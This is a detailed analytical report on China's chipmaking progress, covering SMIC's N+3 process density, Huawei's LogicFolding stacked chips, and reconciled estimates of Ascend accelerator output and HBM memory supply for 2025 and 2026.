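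The finest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nm apart, compared with about 40 nm in N6. Doubling the number of printed lines is no longer enough at that spacing, and Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC uses self-aligned quadruple patterning. In this process, a factory prints lines about 130 nm apart, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of each line. It then removes the original lines, which leaves twice as many lines of film at half the spacing. A second round halves the spacing again.

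Ahmad and Wagner converted these dimensions into transistor density with a standard formula that gives 60% weight to a simple logic gate and 40% to a flip-flop, a circuit that stores one bit. The result was 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter for N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. SMIC had used only DUV to slightly exceed the density of an EUV process, but its method required more steps, cost more and left less room for error in aligning the layers.

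The Kirin 9030 performs about as well as the best Android phones from three years earlier. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt than Huawei's fastest core does on 4.5 watts. Some of that difference comes from Apple's newer TSMC process and some from its better core designs, so it overstates how far behind the N+3 process is.

### Why sources disagree on the name

SMIC has not given N+3 a size in nanometers, so outsiders assign their own. TechInsights has varied its wording. On December 11, 2025, it described N+3 as a scaled version of SMIC's 7 nm technology and found it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as approaching the 5 nm class. In January 2026, the firm used the label "SMIC 7nm N+3" in the title of another report.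 In news coverage, Tom's Hardware stressed that N+3 was not a 5 nm-class process, while heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* emphasized how close it came.

Most of this disagreement is about what to compare. N+3 has a tighter spacing between its finest wires than Intel's 18A, a process two or three generations ahead, which has a spacing of 36 nm in Intel's current laptop chips. Ahmad and Wagner acknowledge that this comparison is cherry-picked. Intel can space the wires on the front of the wafer more widely because it has moved the power wiring to the back.

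Density is a better basis for a name, and by that measure N+3 is closer to 7 nm. It is 5% denser than N6, part of TSMC's 7 nm family, and about 18% less dense than TSMC's 5 nm process. Huawei seems to agree. According to *绝境突围的麒麟芯片* (吕, 2026), He Tingbo, who runs Huawei's semiconductor business, wrote in 2026 that scaling beyond the 7 nm node requires EUV, which Huawei cannot obtain.

If N+3 is a 7 nm process, Khan and Flynn's 2020 forecast that China would not get beyond 7 nm without EUV still held at the end of 2026. It may not hold much longer. Ahmad and Wagner analyzed what SMIC could do next with DUV, and the N+4 process they project would match TSMC's 5 nm density.

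| Process | Uses EUV | Million transistors per mm² | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | Yes | 107.7 | Teardown measurement |
| SMIC N+3 | No | 113.4 | Teardown measurement |
| SMIC N+4 | No | 137.8 | Ahmad and Wagner's estimate of a theoretical design |
| SMIC N+5 | No | 163.6 | Ahmad and Wagner's estimate of a theoretical design |
| TSMC N3P | Yes | About 224 | Epoch AI's figure |

N+4 would need quadruple patterning on more layers. N+5 would also need power wiring on the back of the wafer, which SMIC has never used in a product. Ahmad and Wagner think each change is plausible on its own but expect the difficulties to add up, making N+4 a harder step than N+3 was. Epoch AI likewise expects N+4 to add only about 20%. Its figure of 137 million is so close to theirs that the two are probably the same estimate, so their agreement should not count as confirmation.

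### Wafers and the tools that limited them

According to CSIS's sources, a shortage of etching, deposition and inspection tools, rather than lithography machines, limited SMIC to 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm in early 2025. Quadruple patterning makes this kind of shortage worse, because much of the extra work is depositing and etching films. The shortage also slowed learning, since engineers improve a process by running wafers through it and studying the results.

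The missing tools were already in China. US rules ban sales of some equipment to anyone in the country but restrict other equipment only for certain users and purposes. SiEn and Pensun, the two companies that later passed machines to SMIC, could often buy the second kind without a license. They promised not to make advanced chips and denied any connection with Huawei. Neither had enough customers to keep all its machines busy. A source told CSIS that their policy was to buy everything they could while they could.

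Legally moving such a machine to another factory requires a new license. CSIS considered this requirement a weak deterrent because SMIC was already violating US rules by making 7 nm chips with American equipment.

With the extra machines on site, SMIC was aiming for 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025, according to CSIS's sources. Floor space was now the limit. SMIC's earlier statements implied that SN2, its most advanced factory, had room for about 42,500 wafers a month. To reach the target, SMIC would have to use its neighboring factory as well or fit more equipment into SN2 than planned.

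Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, later estimated that SMIC's capacity would be close to CSIS's target, at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, and would rise to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative, but they counted everything at 7 nm and below, while CSIS's target was for 7 nm specifically. If they were right, SMIC fell about 10% short of the target but still more than doubled its capacity in a year. Their estimate dates from September, so it was partly a forecast, and SMIC has not published a count that could confirm it.

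SMIC's output is also becoming a less complete measure of what China can make. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer, and Patel and colleagues cited reporting that Huawei's own network of factories could produce more than SMIC in 2026. Ahmad and Wagner reported in June 2026 that SMIC was licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese chipmaker, on the government's instructions.

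The controls on lithography had gaps too. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese companies could still buy ASML's NXT:1980, a machine capable of 7 nm production, and some SMIC factories were allowed to have it. As in 2023, Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American restrictions months late or not at all.

### The forecast of a 10-to-15-year lag

In December 2024, ASML chief executive Christophe Fouquet told the Dutch newspaper NRC that the ban on EUV exports would leave China 10 to 15 years behind the West. So far, that forecast is holding up on some measures but not on others.

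Measured by the density of chips on sale, the lag was much shorter, at about five years. TSMC began N6 production in 2020, and SMIC reached a similar density in 2025, a year after Fouquet's forecast. The lag may be growing toward the range he gave. TSMC's 5 nm chips were in phones by late 2020, and Epoch AI thinks N+4 will probably reach Huawei's accelerators with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. That would be a lag of eight years, or somewhat less if a phone chip uses N+4 first.

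The forecast makes more sense if it refers to EUV itself. According to a December 2025 Reuters investigation, ASML built a working EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its machines came out in 2019. A lag of 10 to 15 years from 2019 would put China's first commercial EUV chips between 2029 and 2034.

The same investigation described a Chinese prototype EUV machine, which a team that included former ASML engineers had completed in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine took up nearly a whole factory floor and could generate EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip. The team had trouble obtaining mirrors and other optics as precise as those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic.

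Outsiders already knew about the effort, but not how far it had progressed. Earlier in 2025, CSIS had described two Huawei research sites for chipmaking equipment, one in Shanghai and one in Shenzhen, and cited a Nikkei Asia report that the Shanghai site would cost $1.66 billion. A Shenzhen-based investor said thousands of people were working there, cut off from friends and family because the work was sensitive.

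Even if China produces a working chip in 2028, as the government plans, it would do so nine years after the first commercial chips from ASML's machines, and making a chip in a laboratory is much easier than running a factory all day. The prototype is therefore compatible with Fouquet's forecast, and with Khan's 2021 estimate that China would need at least a decade to develop a commercial machine. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI still expected Chinese EUV production only after 2030. Huawei's plans for this decade do not rely on Chinese EUV machines.

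### Stacking logic instead of shrinking it

LogicFolding is Huawei's name for dividing a processor's circuits between two dies and bonding them face to face. Hybrid bonding joins tiny copper pads on the dies directly, without solder, which allows far more connections than the solder bumps in ordinary HBM stacks. A signal that would have crossed one die can instead travel a short distance to the other. Shorter wires also need fewer buffers, the circuits that refresh a signal along the way. Designers can then run the chip faster, or keep its speed and lower the voltage.

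Huawei introduced the first folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a tri-folding phone on September 7, 2026 (TechNode, 2026). Its two dies measure about 121 mm² each, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). The upper die holds most of the logic, the circuits that calculate, and the lower die holds caches and the connections to the outside. Bùi compares this to an existing AMD design that bonds extra cache to a processor, but notes that Huawei's connections between the dies are much denser and that every major block spans both dies. In the fastest core, for example, the caches sit directly beneath the units that read from them. This first version is therefore more than a processor with added memory but not yet two full layers of logic, and Epoch AI classifies it as partial folding.

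Huawei's main claim is a density of 238 million transistors per square millimeter, up 54% from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro. The company counts the transistors in both dies but the area of only one. Counting both areas gives 119 million per square millimeter, which is lower than the Kirin 9030 Pro's density. The lower die's older process probably explains part of the drop. The vertical connections also take up space, about 8% of the lower die based on an estimate from one teardown. Folding made the chip more compact and shortened its wires, but it did not increase the number of transistors per wafer, and SMIC has had trouble supplying wafers.

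Huawei's method of counting transistors also differs from the one used for factory processes. It gives 155 million per square millimeter for the unfolded Kirin 9030 Pro, while Ahmad and Wagner measured 113.4 million for the process. Adjusting the folded chip's figure by the same ratio gives about 174 million. In June 2026, Sohail repeated a rumor in *New Kirin SoC In The Mate 90 Said To Match TSMC’s 3nm* that the folded chip would match TSMC's 3 nm technology. This holds only if one compares Huawei's unadjusted figure with N3P's 224 million.

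Huawei claims that the folded chip's main processor cores use 41% less power than the older chip's for the same performance. Epoch AI points out that Huawei ran the folded chip at 2.5 GHz and 0.9 volts and the older one at 2.75 GHz and 1.1 volts. Switching power is roughly proportional to clock speed times the square of the voltage, so those settings alone would save about 39%. If Huawei's tests are fair, folding lets the chip do the same work at the lower settings. The folded chip can also run 13% faster at the full 1.1 volts, but without the power saving.

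Even so, this was a real improvement without a new process. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that it cut Huawei's lag behind Apple in phone chips from about four years to three, according to IT之家. However, the folded chip may be difficult to produce. Only the most expensive of the three main Mate 90 models that Huawei launched in October has it, Chu reported in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones* (2026). One analyst quoted by IT之家 suspected low packaging yields, though Huawei may have wanted to reserve the chip for its best phone.

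AI chips are a much harder case. In Epoch AI's example, the yield is 70% for a phone die and 12% for an 800 mm² die. A stack works only if both dies do, so pairing dies at random would give about 50% good stacks for the phone chip and about 1% for the larger chip. Huawei could avoid much of this loss. It already uses dies of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950, which would give about 12% good stacks on the same assumptions. It could also test dies first and bond only good ones, although placing dies one at a time is slower than bonding whole wafers.

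Heat is harder to avoid. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend chip draws hundreds, and in a stack some of the heat has to escape through another working layer. Large dies are also more likely to warp and are harder to align and supply with power.

Huawei has some advantages here. Chinese companies have decades of experience in packaging, the memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding, and the export controls do not cover most bonding equipment. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But memory runs cooler than logic and tolerates defects better, so YMTC's experience may not carry over to an AI accelerator.

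Huawei plans to practice folding on several generations of phone chips before it folds an accelerator. The first folded accelerator will be the Ascend 990, which Epoch AI's version of the roadmap dates to 2030. For phone chips, Huawei expects density to rise by only about 5% a year, to 292 million transistors per square millimeter in 2030, and then to jump to 400 million in 2031. It calls the 2031 density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process. Two layers like the Kirin 9030 Pro's would reach at most 310 million, so reaching 400 million requires another change. Ahmad and Wagner suggest a third layer, much denser printing with DUV, or some use of EUV.

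The equivalence is only in density. Epoch AI expects such a chip to have worse power efficiency and yield than a real 1.4 nm chip, and to cost more. Competitors can also stack their chips, starting from denser processes. Ahmad and Wagner convert Huawei's 2031 target to 295 million transistors per square millimeter on the usual factory measure. Counting both layers in the same way, they calculate 460 million for AMD's MI450X, a 2026 accelerator.

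## How many Ascend chips Huawei would make in 2025

Published forecasts of Huawei's Ascend output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 chips to more than 800,000. Most estimates made after the year ended are close to 800,000, but Huawei has not released a count.

Forecasters counted different things. Huawei was mainly selling two accelerators, the 910B with one logic die and the 910C with two, so a million good dies could become a million 910Bs or half a million 910Cs. SMIC was making dies in Shanghai, and Huawei also had a stock of TSMC dies that it had obtained through intermediaries. Because of that stock, Huawei could sell more chips in 2025 than Chinese factories could make.

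### The forecasts, from February to December

In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs that year. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, noted in its summary of the report that Huawei had made 200,000 910Bs and no 910Cs in 2024. The plan would double the number of chips and require 2.5 times as many dies.

Two higher forecasts followed that spring. The Wall Street Journal's sources expected Huawei to deliver more than 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs in 2025, according to an April summary by TrendForce (2025). The customers included state-owned telecom carriers and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. In May, TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) reported an estimate by Mizuho Securities analyst Vijay Rakesh that also counted the older 910A. Wccftech's *Mizuho* quotes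 his figure as "700k+ units," which he gave as an aside in a note about Nvidia.

The US government's figure was much lower. On June 12, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, testified at the House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget* (2025). He put Huawei's Ascend "production capacity" for the year "at or below 200,000" and expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China. He also warned lawmakers against "a false sense of security" because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. TrendForce reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also estimated 200,000.

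In September, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark." They estimated that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, two and a half times the Financial Times figure, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. The newspaper's forecast implied faster growth, 100% compared with 59%, but its 2025 total was lower because it started from a much lower figure for 2024.

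At the end of that month, *Huawei doubles AI chip output* (Gao, 2025) reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 level. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's figure for the same model. Gao's sources said US sanctions had made it hard for Huawei to ship its products for much of the year. According to The Japan Times's version of the story, the projections included dies Huawei already had in stock.

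In December, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, used two scenarios in *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025). The median case assumed 400,000 chips and the high case 800,000, all of them 910Cs. The paper wrongly described the high case as double the highest public estimate. The Wall Street Journal, Mizuho and SemiAnalysis had all published figures of 700,000 or more.

CFR also cited a range of 300,000 to 400,000 chips from people familiar with Huawei's plans. The lower end matches the number of 910Cs implied by Gao's report, and the upper end matches the Financial Times total for both models. If the range came from those two reports, it combined a count of 910Cs alone with a count of both models.

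CFR made a more serious error when it said SemiAnalysis expected a memory shortage to limit Huawei to 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. In the September article, Patel and colleagues estimated that Chinese-made memory could support 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2026. CFR appears to have assigned this forecast to the wrong year, unless it was using another SemiAnalysis publication. The mistake made one of the highest estimates for 2025 look like one of the lowest, and 400,000 look like the top of the range.

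### Comparison with later estimates

The market research firm IDC estimated that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in 2025, roughly half of the 1.65 million accelerator cards that Chinese companies shipped. Reuters reviewed the IDC data, and Khaleej Times carried its report as *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascends that year.

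These two figures and SemiAnalysis's 805,000 are within 2% of each other, but they may not be independent, so Epoch AI's figure adds little support to SemiAnalysis's. Epoch AI did not explain how it got 800,000, but it used SemiAnalysis's estimates of Chinese memory capacity elsewhere in the same analysis. Both groups put China's stockpile of imported memory at 13 million stacks, and their estimates of 910C production are similar, at 610,000 for Epoch AI and 653,000 for SemiAnalysis.

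Reuters did not say how IDC reached its figure or which Huawei models the figure included. It would be stronger evidence if IDC counted shipments instead of modeling the supply of parts. The Wall Street Journal's forecast came months before the other three, so it did not depend on them, but its sources were anonymous.

Another estimate is hard to reconcile with Huawei shipping 800,000 chips. The Taiwanese research company DIGITIMES expected Chinese companies' shipments of high-end cloud accelerators to grow 136% in 2026, to 2.12 million, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. If Huawei shipped 800,000 of those, the other companies shipped only about 100,000, yet IDC credits Alibaba's chip unit alone with 265,000. DIGITIMES may have left out less powerful chips, or Huawei may have shipped fewer than 800,000.

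The table compares each forecast with 800,000, which is the best available estimate but not an established count.

| Date | Author | Figure for 2025 | What it counts | Basis | Compared with 800,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Financial Times | 400,000 | Packages: 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs | Unnamed sources on Huawei's plans | Half |
| April 2025 | Wall Street Journal | More than 800,000 | Packages: 910B and 910C | Unnamed sources on expected deliveries | Close |
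| May 2025 | Mizuho | More than 700,000 | Packages: 910A, 910B and 910C | Analyst's estimate | Slightly low |
| June 2025 | Kessler | At or below 200,000 | "Production capacity," not defined | Commerce Department assessment | A quarter, if it means finished chips |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Packages shipped | Model estimate | Close |
| September 2025 | Gao | About 300,000 | 910C packages only | Implied by unnamed sources' 2026 figure | About half of later 910C estimates |
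| Cited December 2025 | People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000 to 400,000 | Finished chips | Unnamed sources cited by CFR | Half or less |
| December 2025 | CFR | 400,000 or 800,000 | 910C packages | Assumptions for two scenarios | Half, or equal |

The estimates differ less on total output than on how many of each model Huawei made. If Huawei made only 300,000 910Cs, as Gao's report implies, a total of 800,000 chips would include 500,000 910Bs and require about 1.1 million dies. SemiAnalysis's estimate has almost the same total number of chips, but its mix of models requires about 1.46 million dies, a third more.

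### How many chips come from a wafer

CSIS collected figures from industry sources that make it possible to estimate how many wafers SMIC would need. The 910B die, which the 910C also uses, measures about 666 mm². Dividing the area of a wafer by that figure gives 106 dies, but large rectangles fit poorly inside a circle, and CSIS counted about 80. The calculation for the 910C then has three steps:

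- 80 dies × 20% yield = 16 fully working dies
- 16 dies ÷ 2 dies per chip = 8 possible chips
- 8 chips × 75% packaging yield = 6 finished 910Cs

The 20% yield is the most disputed number. The Financial Times reported nearly 40%, double the yield of a year before, but CSIS's sources stood by 20%. According to Tsai and Li, the higher yield made the Ascend production line profitable for the first time, and Huawei was aiming for 60%. Mizuho estimated the yield at about 30%.

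Doubling the yield raises the number of finished chips per wafer from 6 to 12. This halves the number of wafers SMIC needs for a given output, as the next table shows.

| Die yield | Finished 910Cs per wafer | Wafers per month for 200,000 a year | Wafers per month for 800,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (CSIS) | 6 | 2,800 | 11,100 |
| 30% (Mizuho) | 9 | 1,900 | 7,400 |
| 40% (Financial Times) | 12 | 1,400 | 5,600 |
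| 60% (Huawei's aim) | 18 | 900 | 3,700 |

These numbers are based on the assumption that every chip is a 910C and that the quoted yields apply to single dies. Tsai and Li described the 40% as the yield of the 910C itself. If that figure already includes packaging losses, a wafer would provide 16 finished chips instead of 12.

SMIC was processing about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm in early 2025. Even at a 20% yield, a little over half of that capacity could have supplied the dies for 800,000 910Cs. But Patel and colleagues thought SMIC was giving Ascend a fairly small share of its capacity because phone processors made more business sense. A higher yield would have let Huawei make more accelerators while giving up fewer phones.

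Patel and colleagues wrote in their SemiAnalysis article that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month," but they probably meant millions per year. At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies, including the defective ones. About 320,000 would work at a 20% yield and 640,000 at 40%, which is between 3.8 million and 7.7 million a year.

Other figures support that correction. Patel and colleagues also wrote that less than a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity could produce more than a million dies, which is possible in a year but not in a month. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gave SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's Ascend output as hundreds of thousands of units over half a year.

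SemiAnalysis seems to have confused dies with chips as well. Its article puts SMIC's 2025 output at a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or about 1.5 million chips. But SemiAnalysis also estimated that Huawei could have made 1.175 million Ascends that year with enough memory. The two figures fit together better if the first counts dies. CFR read it that way, citing SemiAnalysis for an estimate of up to 1.5 million dies. These mistakes do not disprove the estimate of 805,000 finished chips, but they are a reason to be cautious about treating it as precise.

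### The dies from Taiwan

Huawei already had a large stock of working dies from TSMC, so it did not have to wait for SMIC's yield to improve. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers in 2024 through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company.

The arrangement came to light in 2024, after someone found a TSMC-made AI chip in Huawei hardware. According to TaiwanPlus' *US Lawmakers Press Trump Administration on AI Chip Exports to China*, the discovery led the Bureau of Industry and Security to tighten its rules. A Taiwanese official told the New York Times that the chips had ended up with Huawei. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a fine of $1 billion or more.

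Estimates of the die bank range from more than 2 million to about 3 million dies. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million. Patel and colleagues estimated more than 2.9 million, and the analyst Lennart Heim about 3 million. CFR also cited nearly 3 million and dated production to 2023 and 2024, while Epoch AI mentioned only 2024.

The reported payment could fit either end of the range. If TSMC charged about $10,000 per wafer, for example, $500 million would have bought 50,000 wafers, enough for 4 million Ascend dies before defects. At a yield of 50%, 2 million of those dies would work, and at about 72%, 2.9 million would. TSMC had been making 7 nm chips since 2018, so both yields are plausible.

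Two million dies are enough for a million 910Cs before packaging losses, or 750,000 at CSIS's packaging yield of 75%. With 2.9 million dies, Huawei could finish about 1.09 million at the same yield. The common estimate that the stock was enough for 1.4 million or 1.5 million 910Cs ignores packaging losses.

If SemiAnalysis's figures are right, TSMC could have supplied the dies for every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. The 805,000 chips shipped in 2025 would have used about 1.9 million dies, including those lost in packaging. If the 507,000 chips shipped in 2024 were all 910Bs, they would have used about 700,000 more. The total of 2.6 million is less than the 2.9 million in the die bank. With only the 2 million dies that CSIS reported, Huawei would have needed about 600,000 from SMIC. Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was using dies from both companies and expected the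 TSMC stock to run out by about mid-2026.

The most direct evidence of where the dies came from is a teardown by TechInsights (2025), which announced in August 2025 that it had released its first analyses of a 910C to subscribers. In October, Bloomberg reported the main finding, that the chip contained parts from TSMC and South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI identifies the TSMC parts as logic dies and the Korean parts as high-bandwidth memory.

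Some people drew broader conclusions from the teardown. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025), argued in a December letter to Lutnick that Huawei's flagship chip was not made in China. He added that it was far from clear whether China could produce it at scale, "or even at all." CFR raised the possibility that SMIC had made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies.

The teardown showed that Huawei was using foreign parts in chips sold in 2025, but not what share of all 910Cs contained them. CSIS's sources had given a specific yield for 910B dies made by SMIC, so SMIC could probably produce at least some. The number it made for chips sold in 2025 remains unknown.

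### What Kessler's 200,000 meant

Most people thought Kessler was giving a limit on how many finished chips Huawei could make. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Huawei could make "just 200,000" Ascends that year. Zafar, in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*, described the figure as the most China could produce. CFR applied it to all Chinese AI chips, although Kessler had mentioned only Ascend. If he did mean finished Ascends, his figure was probably too low by a factor of four.

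He may instead have meant the chips Huawei could make with dies from SMIC. At a 20% yield, 200,000 910Cs would take about 2,800 wafers a month, or 14% of SMIC's 7 nm capacity in early 2025. That fits SemiAnalysis's view that Ascend received a small share of that capacity. The other 600,000 chips would have used about 1.6 million TSMC dies, after allowing for packaging losses. Even CSIS's lower estimate of the die bank would cover that.

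Kessler's wording gives this reading little support. He referred to Huawei's capacity without limiting it to domestic dies, and he then said where the chips would be delivered. Capacity usually means the most a factory could make, and SMIC's 20,000 wafers a month could have provided dies for about 1.4 million 910Cs a year at the reported 20% yield. To get a capacity of 200,000, Kessler would have had to assume that most of the wafers would go to other products, or that something else, such as memory, would limit production.

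The Commerce Department also knew about the TSMC dies. It had tightened its foundry rules in January 2025, and government officials had given CSIS the figure of more than 2 million before Kessler testified. Either Kessler left these dies out of his estimate without telling lawmakers, or his department greatly underestimated how many of them Huawei would turn into finished chips in 2025. His published testimony doesn't explain his method, so we can't tell which.

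The figure of 200,000 was therefore probably wrong as a forecast of how many Ascends Chinese companies would receive in 2025, though it could have been about right as an estimate of SMIC's contribution. SMIC's contribution mattered more for later years because Huawei could use the TSMC dies only once. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought SMIC was expanding fast enough to replace those dies and expected imported memory to become the tighter limit.

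## The memory shortage predicted for 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would run out of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025. A year later, Epoch AI estimated that output was nearly doubling, from 800,000 chips to 1.5 million. The prediction failed mainly because Huawei designed an accelerator around slower memory. Patel and colleagues seem to have been roughly right about how much HBM Chinese factories would make.

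### The forecast

According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese companies had obtained about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between December 2, 2024, when the US government announced its memory controls, and December 31, when companies had to comply. Samsung had failed to get its HBM into Western accelerators, so it sold to Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei.

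The forecast then takes a few steps:

- 13 million stacks ÷ 8 stacks per 910C = memory for about 1.6 million chips
- At the rate Huawei was using it, this stock would run out around the end of 2025
- In 2026, ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of ordinary working memory (DRAM), would produce about 2 million HBM stacks
- That would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs

Output would therefore fall by more than 60% from the 805,000 chips they expected for 2025. They thought Huawei would have enough logic dies to make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited. They also pointed to recent trade talks, in which Chinese officials had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but had not asked for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

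The forecast assumed that no more HBM would be smuggled into China. Patel and colleagues acknowledged that CXMT might do better if it kept stockpiling tools or improved its yields. They dismissed slower memory, such as the LPDDR found in phones and laptops, as "not suitable" for leading language models.

### What Huawei planned

Gao reported later that month that Huawei would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. According to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, the company was also planning to make 100,000 units of a four-die successor and to use up to 1.6 million dies. These figures are consistent, since 600,000 chips with two dies and 100,000 with four require exactly 1.6 million. Huawei's reported plan was therefore for about 700,000 finished chips, more than twice what Patel and colleagues thought the memory would allow.

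A Bloomberg analyst quoted by Gulf News expected Huawei to keep relying on stockpiled foreign HBM in 2026. That would be possible only if the stockpile lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected. The people who described the plan did not say where the memory would come from.

Expectations rose further in 2026. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends that year. The four-die chip did not appear, and the Ascend 950 has two smaller dies, so the amount of silicon grew less than the number of chips. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, Huawei needed about 3 million good dies for its 2026 output, almost twice the number in the 2025 plan, but only about a third more silicon area.

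### Estimates of what Huawei made

Epoch AI estimated 2026 output separately for each source of memory.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory | What Patel and colleagues expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably made in China | Dismissed this kind of memory as unsuitable |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile, which memory smuggled in 2025 helped preserve | Stock gone by about the end of 2025 |
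| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | Enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | Assumed no smuggling |

Half of these chips are 950PRs, which probably do not use HBM. The other 750,000 do, compared with 800,000 Ascends in 2025, so Huawei's production of chips with HBM may have fallen after all, but only by about 6%. The 950PR accounts for all the growth in total output.

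The 750,000 figure is a reported Huawei plan that Epoch AI took from Tom's Hardware, and the other three figures in the table are estimates from Epoch AI's model of memory supply, so none of them is a count. Epoch AI notes that its total matches the Wall Street Journal's, but this is weak confirmation because both partly reflect what Huawei expected to ship. Epoch AI published its estimate in September, before the 950DT's planned launch in the fourth quarter.

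By then, however, SMIC had probably started all the logic dies Huawei could use in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. At that pace, a chip finished in December would have begun production in April. The main uncertainties left in September were yield, packaging and memory.

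The $12 billion revenue figure in that article's title suggests that 1.5 million may be too high. It works out to $8,000 per chip. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the 950DT, so 320,000 of them would bring in $6.4 billion and leave less than $5,000 for each of the other chips. Huawei may sell those chips cheaply, keep many for its own cloud business, or receive payment in 2027. Otherwise it probably expected to sell fewer than 1.5 million.

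Later reports show that the 950 is in use, but not how many Huawei made. Huawei admitted at its annual conference in September that it could not meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that Huawei would start renting out clusters of 950s in China on September 30 and abroad on November 30.

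The first Chinese computing cluster built with the 950DT began operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). The project cost about $150 million. Even if all that money had gone to chips at $20,000 each, it would have bought only 7,500. So the 950DT arrived on time, but this cluster accounts for at most about 2% of the 320,000 units that Epoch AI estimated.

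### How long the stockpile lasted

Epoch AI starts from the same 13 million stacks as Patel and colleagues and assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which gives 10.4 million. It then subtracts the memory used to make 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025. A 910B uses four stacks and a 910C uses eight, so the finished chips contained about 6.1 million. Epoch AI assumes that packaging ruins a fifth of the chips, which brings the total used to 7.6 million. At the same loss rate, the remaining 2.8 million would be enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs.

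The result depends heavily on how many chips Huawei had already made with this stock. If all the Ascends that Patel and colleagues counted for 2024 and 2025 used memory from the 13 million stacks, Huawei would have had enough left for fewer than 60,000 910Cs, and the forecast that the stock would run out around the end of 2025 would have been nearly right.

The two groups may mean different things by the 13 million stacks. Epoch AI describes them as a stockpile that Huawei built in the last few months of 2024, so chips made earlier that year would have used other memory. Patel and colleagues seem to mean all the HBM that China had obtained. Nobody outside Huawei and its suppliers has counted the stacks, so the true remainder could be anywhere between these figures, or outside that range if the 13 million is wrong. Even with the lower figure, output in 2026 would have been about 1.3 million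 chips, so the stockpile is not the main reason the prediction failed.

### Smuggled memory

The table's figure of 430,000 910Cs is higher than the 280,000 in this calculation because of memory smuggled in 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used this memory in some of its 2025 chips, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips in 2026. Those 150,000 chips and the 80,000 950DTs depended on smuggling, for a total of about 230,000 in 2026.

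Patel and colleagues alleged that two companies, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, got around the controls on separately sold HBM by supplying China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached. They believed this trade had stopped by September 2025, because the companies' revenues had returned to normal after SemiAnalysis exposed it.

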